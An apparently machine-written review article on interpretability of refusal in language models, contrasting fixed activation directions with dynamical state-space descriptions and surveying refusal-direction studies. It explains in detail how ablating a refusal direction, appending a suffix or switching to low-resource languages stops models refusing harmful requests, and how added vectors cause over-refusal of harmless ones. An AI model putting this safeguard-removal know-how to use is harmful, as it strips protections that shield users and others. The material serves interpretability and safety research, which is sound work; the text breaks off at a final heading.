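# Fixed Directions or State-Space Trajectories: How to Describe a Language Model's Behaviour

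## Activations, directions, states and trajectories

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token from the input text, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out how these numbers relate to what the model does. For example, they often describe refusal, in which a chat model declines to carry out a request, by a single direction in the space of activations. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record many neurons at once, but they more often describe a state that moves through a space and a rule for where it goes next. Both descriptions start from the same kind of data but imply different things about it.

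### How a transformer builds an activation

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, begins by converting each token into a vector, an ordered list of n numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, n is 4,096. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. If h(l) is the vector on entering layer l, then

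h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)).

This running sum is the residual stream, a central term in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, an early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. This lets layers pass information forward. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them from there. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

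The function f stands for two operations. Attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from itself and the tokens before it. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then works on each token's vector separately. Each operation adds its own output, so the stream changes twice per layer, and Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, accordingly sampled it at 64 points in Llama's 32 layers. Attention is the only route from one token's vector to another's, and in models that generate text it runs one way: later tokens draw on earlier ones, never the reverse. The short formula hides this. For the token at position t, the full update is

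h_t(l+1) = h_t(l) + f_l(h_1(l), …, h_t(l)).

Each layer has its own function f_l, which takes as input the vectors of all the tokens so far. Both facts make it harder to treat h as the state of a dynamical system.

### A direction is a readout

A direction is a vector w with as many entries as the activation x. The dot product of the two is a single number,

y = w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n,

and if w has length one, y measures how far x extends along w. For a refusal direction, a high y should go with refusing and a low y with complying. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) puts the assumption exactly: the projection onto the direction should be monotonically related to the presence of the property. The formula contains no reference to time, or to how the model arrived at x. Calling the direction fixed adds a further assumption, that w keeps its meaning at every token, turn and context where a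 researcher applies it.

The word "direction" is used both for the vector that reads a feature and for the vector that writes it, and the two can differ. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) model an activation as a sum of features, each with a strength and a representation vector, and read each feature back with a separate probe vector. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). Projecting this onto cat's own vector gives 5, which is too high because it includes 3 from happy. The probe (1, −1) gives exactly 2. A good probe for a feature has to be at right angles to the other features' representation vectors, but it need not point along that feature's own. So the best vector for detecting refusal may be a poor one to add to cause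 refusal.

A feature can be present in an activation as a direction even when no linear probe can read it accurately, so a failed probe is also weaker evidence of absence than it looks. Suppose at most k of m possible features are active in any one text. A non-linear method can recover them from roughly k log(m/k) dimensions, but Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts need a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of k.

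### A dynamical model is a rule

A dynamical model describes change. In discrete steps it has the form

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)),

where x is the state, u is whatever arrives from outside, and F is the rule. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, write the continuous version, dx/dt = f(x, u), with x standing for the firing rates of a population of neurons. The space of all possible states is the state space, and the sequence of states that a system passes through is its trajectory.

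A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged when no input arrives. If nearby states return to it, the fixed point is an attractor, and its basin is the region from which they return. (Some attractors are cycles and not points.) A one-number example has all of these features:

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) − 0.5x(t)³ + u(t).

With u at zero, the fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. A state that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61 and so on until it settles at 1, while one that starts at −0.2 settles at −1. So −1 and 1 are attractors, and 0 is the boundary between their basins. *Core motifs predict dynamic attractors in combinatorial threshold-linear networks* calls this sort of fixed point a tipping point.

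If the system is at rest at −1, a single push of 0.8 moves the state to −0.2, and it then slides back. A second push of 0.8 ten steps later has no more effect than the first. But if the second push comes on the next step, before the state has recovered, it carries the state to about 0.5 and the system ends up at 1, so the system has a crude memory. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar device, a one-bit switch whose output should match the sign of the latest input pulse, to show how a rule of this kind can carry out a computation.

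A readout gives the current value of some property, and a rule gives the next state. The two are compatible, and neuroscientists routinely use both. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* gives the simplest pairing, a linear rule x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) with a linear readout y(t) = Cx(t) + d. If C has only one row, that row is a direction, and y(t) shows how the trajectory moves along it.

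Projecting a trajectory onto one line hides any movement at right angles to that line. Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with a trajectory that loops out from the origin and back. They argue that motor cortex can prepare a reach while the arm stays still by building up activity along dimensions that do not drive the muscles. A language model's refusal readout could likewise stay flat while its activation moves somewhere that changes the next reply. It is just as easy to overinterpret a readout. One that rises and falls over a conversation may only be following the incoming messages, with no interesting rule behind it.

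### What counts as time, and what counts as the state

A brain changes in physical time, but Fernando and Guitchounts point out that transformers lack the inherent temporal dynamics of recurrent networks. A researcher therefore has to choose a time variable t, which can be layers, tokens (or the longer steps of a written chain of reasoning), or the turns of a conversation.

A state must contain everything that, together with the next input, determines what happens next. For example, a photograph of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing shows its position but not which way it is moving. Predicting its next position requires knowing its velocity as well, and the two together are enough. This definition gives a practical test of whether a proposed state x is complete. If two cases have the same x and receive the same input u, but their next values of x differ by more than chance allows, then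 x is not the whole state.

When layers serve as time steps, the input arrives at the start and the number of steps is fixed. The rule changes at every step because each layer has its own weights. The state at layer l consists of the vectors of all the tokens at that layer. A researcher who follows only the last token, as Fernando and Guitchounts mostly did, leaves out part of the state, and the earlier tokens then act like an unrecorded input. The concept of an attractor also fits transformers awkwardly, because it concerns where a system goes if it keeps running, and a transformer stops after its last layer.

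The weights stay the same from one token to the next, which is closer to the textbook case, but the state grows. The last token's final-layer vector determines the probabilities of the next token but not of the one after it, because attention will then draw on every earlier token at every layer. The whole text so far is sufficient, since with fixed weights it determines every activation. Any state of fixed size, such as one activation or a handful of projections, is therefore an approximation, and how much information it loses is an empirical question. Each new input token comes from the user while the model processes a prompt, and from the model's own previous output, usually drawn partly at random, once it starts to write.

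If each turn is a time step, the user's message is the natural input and the conversation so far is the state. People notice at this scale that a model has started to give in to the user or has become fixed in its position. There is less data at this scale, because a ten-turn conversation yields only ten steps, while a single long answer can yield thousands if each token is a step.

### Where the two descriptions came from

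The idea that networks store features as directions goes back at least to word embeddings. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus that for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the name "linear representation hypothesis" spread after Elhage and colleagues stated the general claim in 2022. It counts 2 new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, has counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak form, that some features are directions, is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is well defined only when it names the model, the place in the network, the feature and the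 dataset. The choice of feature alone can change the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones scored 62 to 75 per cent, while probes for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 per cent.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into a research programme for reading high-level concepts such as honesty from a model's activations, and for controlling behaviour by changing those activations. Their basic method gives the model pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, takes the differences between the activations, and keeps the direction along which these differences vary most. They measure the concept by taking the dot product of an activation with this direction, the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough to find it. They also plotted a dishonesty readout for every layer and token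 of a model's answer, which in effect shows a trajectory through fixed directions. A reading vector used for control pushes the same way whatever the input, which they considered a drawback, and they got stronger results from vectors computed separately for each input. The paper draws on a school of neuroscience that looks for cognition in the activity of whole populations of neurons. It makes less use of that school's interest in how this activity moves, and its conclusion leaves trajectories and state spaces to future work.

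Neuroscientists turned to studying populations of neurons after struggling to explain motor cortex one neuron at a time. The older approach looked for the feature of the world that makes each neuron fire, and it worked well in early visual cortex. In motor cortex, researchers could correlate single neurons with the direction or speed of a reach, but Vyas and colleagues recount that they never agreed on which quantity the neurons represented. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* notes that the correlations were also unstable over time. However, neurons that were hard to interpret individually could follow fairly simple dynamics as a population, so researchers began fitting models to recorded activity to find the rule that generates it. They still dispute whether such a rule counts as an explanation. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms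 in Cognitive Neuroscience* distinguishes a strong view, on which trajectories explain a computation by themselves, from a weak view, on which they are a useful summary of parts still to be identified.

Only part of this history supports using trajectories to describe language models. The trouble with single neurons doesn't count against directions, because a direction is already a population measure that combines thousands of units. The instability over time is more relevant. If a refusal direction changed its meaning between the first and tenth turns of a conversation, interpretability researchers would face a problem similar to the old one in motor cortex.

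### What each description would let a researcher do

A researcher can use a fixed direction to predict from the current activation whether the model is about to refuse. This takes one dot product per token, which is little enough computation to run on every conversation. The researcher can also intervene by adding or removing the vector, but can't tell from the direction when to intervene or how long the effect will last.

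A correct dynamical model should predict behaviour further ahead. Given the current state and a planned series of messages, it should predict whether the language model will be refusing three turns later, and whether a push in one direction will fade or persist. It might detect that a conversation is close to a boundary while the refusal readout still looks normal. It should also show where a small intervention would be enough. In the example above, a push of 0.8 fails from rest but succeeds one step after another push.

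To get these advantages, the researcher has to define time and the state, and collect far more data than a few dozen pairs of prompts. Versteeg and colleagues also warn that a fitted model can reproduce recorded activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong rule. A fairer test would use pairs of conversations that have the same refusal readout at turn five and receive the same message at turn six. A forecast from the readout alone must be the same for both. If the model repeatedly refuses in one and complies in the other, the readout is missing relevant information, and the practical question is whether a fitted rule can predict which conversation will end in refusal.

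## Finding one refusal direction and testing it

The best-known evidence for a fixed direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They first looked for a "refusal circuit", the attention heads and neurons that produce refusals, but found only a rough outline that taught them little, as they explain in an earlier blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful prompts produce the same feature partway through the network and the model refuses when this feature is present. If so, removing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

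### From two sets of prompts to one vector

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions from existing safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. A chat model receives each instruction inside a template, which places a few fixed tokens after it to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. At these tokens the model has read the whole request but has not yet written anything. For layer l and template token i, the difference in means is

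r_i(l) = μ_i(l) − ν_i(l),

where μ_i(l) is the average activation over the harmful prompts and ν_i(l) the average over the harmless ones. Whatever varies in the same way within both sets tends to cancel, and whatever differs systematically between them remains. The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and length one.

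Suppose activations had only two entries, and averaged (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (2, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). The second entry of r is 0 because the two averages have the same second entry.

The calculation gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, so there are 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on 32 further prompts of each kind. To save time, they looked only at the first token of the answer and scored refusal as the log-odds that this token begins a stock refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They chose the candidate whose removal lowered the score most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero, which means better than even odds of a refusal.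 Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The vector also had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers, because one close to the output might block only the word "I" and not the decision to refuse.

The best refusal direction came from a layer about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B but more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. In most models it came from the last template token, though in Llama 3 8B it came from the first.

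### Adding the vector and removing it

The first causal test is a form of steering. Arditi and colleagues added the winning vector to the activation of every token, at the layer it came from:

x′ = x + r.

In the two-entry example, this moves the harmless average from (1, 1) to (3, 1), exactly where the harmful average lies.

The second test is ablation. It removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction, at every token and every layer:

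x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂.

For the harmful average (3, 1), the dot product r̂·x is 3, so ablation gives (0, 1). An individual activation of (2.5, 4) becomes (0, 4), because ablation changes only the component along the direction. The harmless average also becomes (0, 1), so no later layer can use this direction to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

Subtracting r is a cruder alternative to ablation. It moves the harmful average to (1, 1), as intended, but moves the harmless average to (−1, 1), where neither kind of prompt normally lies. Subtraction stopped refusals about as well as ablation but did more damage. Arditi and colleagues measured how badly Llama 3 8B predicted its own ordinary answers. This error rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction.

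They ran both tests on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The ablation test used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, and the addition test used 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". For the ablation test, they also used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each answer was safe. The ablation test needs both scores because an answer can apologise and then comply, or contain no apology and still give nothing harmful.

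The models behaved as the hypothesis predicted. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 1 per cent and safe answers from 97 to 15 per cent. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". These models are now several generations old, and Arditi and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary ones.

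These interventions are much better evidence than an accurate probe. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways, so a probe can separate them using something that has no effect on the answer. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a classifier whose direction detected harmful prompts well. Amplifying that direction did not control refusal, while amplifying the difference in means did.

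### The same direction in other languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a refusal direction computed from English prompts alone also works in 13 other languages. If the direction only picked up certain English words, it should fail on the same requests in Thai. The tests used 572 harmful prompts per language and models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Ablating the English direction substantially raised compliance in every language in which the models normally refused. Ablating a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90 per cent or more across languages. Adding the English direction reduced compliance, and in Gemma 2 9B compliance fell to zero for most languages.

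I would not expect this if the direction were an accidental by-product of the prompts, and it is the best evidence that a direction can keep its meaning when the context changes.

 The vectors for different languages were also nearly parallel.

Models still refuse harmful prompts less reliably outside English. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent of them in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which lie closer together along the same direction. The harmful prompts that got past refusal lay between the two clusters, which supports this explanation. The paper's separation scores fit it less well, since Yoruba scored higher than German in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model refuses far more reliably in German.

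Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In Belarusian, ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful prompts from about a quarter to 99 per cent, and adding it cut compliance to 1 per cent. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already complied with roughly nine harmful prompts in ten, and adding the English direction reduced this only to 41 and 43 per cent. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik worked much less well. Ablating the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only from 5 to 6 per cent. The method may explain this failure, because a difference in means can isolate refusal only if the model treats harmful and harmless prompts differently.

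Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, used the English direction to restore refusal in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The largest gains are hard to interpret because applying the direction also made Llama 3 8B refuse almost every harmless request, and Faruna did not measure harmless refusals on Llama 3.1 70B, where the gains came close to 100 percentage points. The result for Mistral 7B in Igala is clearer, since refusals of harmful requests rose by 75 percentage points and the model refused only 6 per cent of harmless ones. In Arabic, applying the direction made Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-7B refuse less often, which conflicts with the transfer that Wang and colleagues found. The cause of this conflict is unclear because the two studies applied the direction differently.

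### Newer models and other architectures

Researchers now repeat the two tests as a routine check. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) runs them on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B before turning to questions about hazardous knowledge. Ablation made the models less likely to refuse these questions in open-ended form but barely changed the probability of the correct letter in multiple-choice form, so it had not simply damaged the models' knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a single intervention made every answer from the Qwen3 and Gemma models begin with refusal wording.

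In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) got more mixed results. Preventing one layer from writing along the refusal direction cut refusals from 57.5 per cent to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100 per cent to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90 to 47.5 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated refusal in the same Llama model by ablating the direction at all layers, so intervening at only one layer may explain why more refusals remained here.

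The OLMo result also depended on the procedure. When Reblitz-Richardson instead projected the direction out of the whole activation at one layer, 17 of 100 harmful requests switched from refusal to compliance and 33 switched the other way. Five random directions of the same size changed no decisions. The direction therefore affects OLMo's decisions, but removing it this way does not consistently make the model comply.

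Ablating a refusal direction fails most clearly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed only 4 per cent of refusals. Ablating one averaged over the written reasoning stopped 88 per cent, but only by making the text incoherent. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in a reasoning model depends partly on the reasoning it has already written.

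A refusal direction can work in networks that have a recurrent state. Falcon-Mamba has no attention and carries information from token to token in a state of fixed size. Bosco and Srinivasan ran Falcon-Mamba and transformers on the same prompts, fitted a linear map between their activations, and used the map to translate the refusal direction from one model to another. Ablating the translated direction weakened refusal about as much as ablating the target model's own direction, while ablating a random direction sent through the same map weakened it far less. The map is essential because there is no reason to expect two models to use the same coordinates. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a refusal vector from a model that fills in masked tokens had no measurable effect when it was applied to Llama 3 8B without a map.

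### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues named the vector the "refusal direction" for what it does, and acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger. Their prompts are not enough to determine what it represents, because the harmful and harmless sets differ in topic and format as well as in whether the model refuses. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses a better design, with 269 matched groups of prompts in which small edits remove the reason for refusing but keep the topic, key terms and structure.

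One experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the direction represents refusal rather than harm. They added a near-nonsense string to the end of harmful requests, which stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing. The requests were as harmful as before, but their activations now aligned with the direction about as weakly as those of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. The experiment tested only one such refusal-suppressing string on one model.

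Another experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the direction represents harm. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, do not refuse by default, but harmful prompts still aligned with the chat model's refusal direction in them. Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety training had repurposed an existing feature. Reblitz-Richardson computed the direction separately in the base and chat versions of OLMo-3 and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155, where 1 would mean the same direction. That is about twice what a matched null model gives, but it suggests that later training built most of the chat model's direction. Both findings can be true, because harmful prompts can project more strongly than harmless ones onto the chat model's direction even if it overlaps only slightly with the base model's own.

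The direction does not cover every kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated a direction computed from safety refusals, but many refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests remained.

### When the model decides

Neither causal test shows when refusal is determined. Ablation acts at every layer and on every token, including those the model generates, so it would stop refusal whether the direction mattered throughout or only at one token in one layer. Addition acts at only one layer, but still on every token.

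For the same reason, successful ablation does not prove that the direction is fixed. The refusal direction could differ from layer to layer, and removing one vector everywhere would still work if the refusal signal had to pass through a layer where that vector matched its direction. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the direction changes across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal directions from one language resembled the difference-in-means vectors of another most closely around layer 12.

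Choosing the best of 160 candidate directions makes a layer and a token position part of the description. For Llama 3 8B, the full claim is that the vector computed at layer 12 and the first template token controls refusal under these interventions. Layers and tokens are two possible time axes for a dynamical model, so choosing this vector also fixes a moment on each.

The tests also don't show whether refusal would persist after the push stopped. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* suggests that once the feature appears, the model writes in a "should refuse" mode, which would last over many tokens. This is a claim about dynamics, and a push that never stops cannot test it. In the one-number system from the previous section, starting from rest at −1, a single push of 0.8 fades, but a steady push of 0.3 carries the state past zero on the seventh step. Even a system with no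 memory would respond for as long as the push continued. To find out whether the mode lasts, a researcher would have to add the vector at a few tokens, stop, and see whether the model goes on refusing.

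## Checking whether one direction is enough at a single position

If refusal outlasts the push that caused it, a description of refusal has to include time. But a single direction can fail to describe refusal even at one layer and one token, where time plays no part. Refusal may depend on several directions, or the relevant activations may lie along a curve. A researcher who doesn't check for these possibilities first could fit a dynamical model to something that a second direction would have explained.

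### Finding directions by their effects

A difference in means depends only on how the model represents two sets of prompts. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched instead for directions that had the intended effects on the model's behaviour. They started with a random vector and, keeping the model's weights fixed, improved it by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to reduce an error. The error was high if adding the vector didn't make the model refuse harmless requests, if ablating it didn't stop the model refusing harmful ones, or if ablating it changed the model's answers to harmless ones.

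In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating these directions stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means, with fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, ablating the difference in means lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating the new direction lowered it only to 67.9. So the direction that Arditi and colleagues used is not the only one that controls refusal, and ablating it has more side effects than ablating some others.

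Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for a concept cone, a whole set of directions that all affect refusal. A cone consists of every combination

r = λ_1b_1 + … + λ_Nb_N, with each λ_i at least zero,

where the basis vectors b_1 to b_N are at right angles to one another. With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Negative weights are not allowed because subtracting a basis vector would work against refusal.

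They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To measure how well a cone worked, they drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one. The weakest of these directions had much less effect as the cone gained dimensions, particularly in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. A five-dimensional cone therefore does not mean that a model has five separate refusal mechanisms.

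### Right angles do not guarantee independence

Two directions at right angles do not always work separately. Ablating one leaves the activation's dot product with the other unchanged at first, but can change that dot product after the next layer. For example, suppose that the activation is (3, 1, 12), with v = (1, 0, 0) and r = (0, 1, 0), and that the next layer adds the first entry to the second. The result is (3, 4, 12), which has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with r. If a researcher ablates v first, the layer receives (0, 1, 12) and adds zero to the second entry, so the cosine similarity with r is only 0.08.

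Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and ablating either of the two weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v satisfy it if, at every layer l under study,

cos(x(l), r) = cos(x_v(l), r) and cos(x(l), v) = cos(x_r(l), v),

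where x_v(l) is the activation at layer l when the researcher has ablated v there and at all earlier layers, and x_r(l) is the same for r.

By penalising violations of this condition during the search, they found several directions that nearly satisfied it and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did. Each further direction had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and ablating four stopped more than ablating the difference in means. Ablating the differences in means from several layers together brought no such improvement.

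The directions may be less distinct than they seem, because the search optimised all of them towards the same example answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues had generated using the difference in means. Such a search can also find directions that affect the output but that the model rarely uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this second problem by showing that text added to a prompt could shift the activation along one of the independent directions.

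### How many directions can act as one control

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, gives the most detailed comparison of refusal directions. They computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, lacked information, exceeded the model's abilities, or treated the model as a person ("humanising" requests). In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions recomputed from fresh samples of the same category had similarities above 0.95, so chance variation between samples cannot explain the differences.

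Adding these directions, however, had very similar effects. At high strength, each direction made Gemma refuse nearly everything. That is weak evidence on its own, because any strong enough push towards refusal would have this effect. Intermediate strengths are more informative. Adding the crime direction at strength 30 made Gemma refuse 98 per cent of harmful prompts and 66 per cent of harmless ones. The humanising direction needed strength 60 for a similar result, with refusal rates of 100 and 66 per cent. The two directions produced almost the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.41.

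A simple model explains how different directions can all increase refusal. Suppose that later layers compute a single refusal score, s = w·x, where w has length one. Adding a vector d of length one at strength α changes the score by α(w·d). Any direction with a positive w·d therefore raises the score, though a smaller w·d requires a larger α for the same effect. Two such directions can be at right angles. If w = (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both raise the score by 0.71 per unit of strength. In a larger space, two directions might each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with w, while their remaining components are at right angles to each other. Their similarity to each other would then be 0.71², or about 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found.

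Ablation is more sensitive to the angle. If the part of an activation that drives refusal lies along w, ablating d reduces the score by only the fraction (w·d)², which is half in this example. Ablating a direction can therefore be a poor way to remove refusal even if adding it causes refusal effectively.

The ablation results fit this fairly well. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction computed from safety prompts, Gemma stopped refusing requests for hate speech or help with crimes, but it still refused 34 to 45 per cent of the non-safety requests it had previously refused. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B kept 28 to 49 per cent of their non-safety refusals, except for incomplete requests, where they kept 11 and 15 per cent. These figures are harder to interpret because the test used requests that Gemma had refused, and the other two models may have answered some of them even without the ablation.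 In Gemma, more than half of the non-safety refusals also disappeared, so the categories share a large part of whatever controls refusal.

A failed ablation can also mean that the researcher has estimated the direction badly. On the same set of requests that Gemma refused, none of the 11 category directions removed more than 14 per cent of refusals. Directions computed from a mixture of all the categories removed 46 per cent on average, and the average rose to 79 per cent when the mixture contained only short questions with clear refusals. Even two directions from the same safety dataset, each computed from 32 harmful prompts, removed 2 and 76 per cent. It is worth trying a better sample of prompts before adding dimensions.

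The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. In Gemma, every refusal caused by the humanising direction cited the model's limitations, while every refusal caused by the general safety direction cited harm, ethics or the law. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the humanising direction most often produced safety wording. One dimension may therefore be nearly enough to describe whether a model refuses, but describing the kind of refusal takes more than one.

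Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, to look for what the directions have in common. They listed the 1,000 features most associated with each of the 11 kinds of refusal, and almost 900 appeared on every list. Some of this overlap comes from the method, because they compared ten of the 11 kinds with the same pool of harmless prompts.

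The single-score model is also a reason to be cautious about concept cones. Five directions at right angles can each have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the same w, and every non-negative combination of them will raise the score. Ablating one of the five would remove only a fifth of the score. The cones also passed ablation tests, so a single linear score is probably too simple an explanation, unless a small reduction is enough to make the model answer. Representational independence does not settle whether there is a single score, because two directions can leave each other unchanged and still contribute to the same score later.

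Extra dimensions can be harmful in practice. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) examines steering vectors that are meant to change other behaviours but also weaken refusal. In most settings, removing one refusal dimension from these vectors was enough to fix the problem. Removing four or eight also weakened the intended effect, with no proportional gain in safety.

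The number of dimensions may depend partly on a model's training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) attributes the low dimensionality of refusal partly to training examples whose refusals begin with the same few words, and reports that more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions. If so, results from one model may not hold for another trained on different data.

### Different reasons for refusing

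The categories that Joad and colleagues compared differ in topic as well as in the reason for refusing, so some of the angle between their directions may come from topic. Son, Kim and colleagues largely removed this problem in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by using matched groups of four prompts. One prompt in each group asks about something invented, so the model can't know the answer. Another makes a similar request about something real but sensitive. The other two are versions of these that the model should answer. The analysis covers the 213 of 269 groups in which all six models refused and answered as intended.

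The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models, measured at the layer where they were most similar. These are higher than most similarities in the 11-category comparison, though choosing the layer this way raises the figures. If two unit vectors have a similarity of 0.70, each has a similarity of 0.92 with the direction halfway between them, leaving a perpendicular remainder of length 0.39. Son and colleagues found that this remainder affects the reason the model gives for refusing. The shared part favours words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words about uncertainty from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". This difference became pronounced only in the last layers.

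A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because safety refusals rely more on what the two kinds of refusal share. Another possible reason is that the unanswerable questions contain invented names. A probe could learn to detect those names, which wouldn't help it classify safety prompts.

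A model can recognise that a question has no answer without refusing it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) used the activations of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B to find the ten dimensions that best distinguish impossible questions from answerable ones. At least 96 per cent of the safety-refusal direction, measured by squared length, lay outside these dimensions. This seems to conflict with the large overlap that Son and colleagues found, but they kept only questions that the models refused, so their directions include refusal as well as recognition of the problem.

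The same distinction applies to harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified one direction for judging a request harmful and another for refusing it. Pushing along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the judgement about harm. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a model can refuse a request it judges harmless.

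Later work found the same separation in other models. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in the reasoning model GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the change in activation that accompanies refusal had a similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. Small similarities are weak evidence on their own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. Zhao and colleagues' steering results are more convincing because steering along the two directions had different effects.

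The usual comparison is between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, which differ in both harm and refusal. Joad and colleagues also compared harmless prompts that Gemma wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it answered. A pure refusal direction should appear in both comparisons, but the directions they found had average similarities of only about 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the prompts. Distinguishing a model that fails to detect harm in a request from one that detects it and complies requires at least two readouts.

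### Why steering vectors work on some inputs and fail on others

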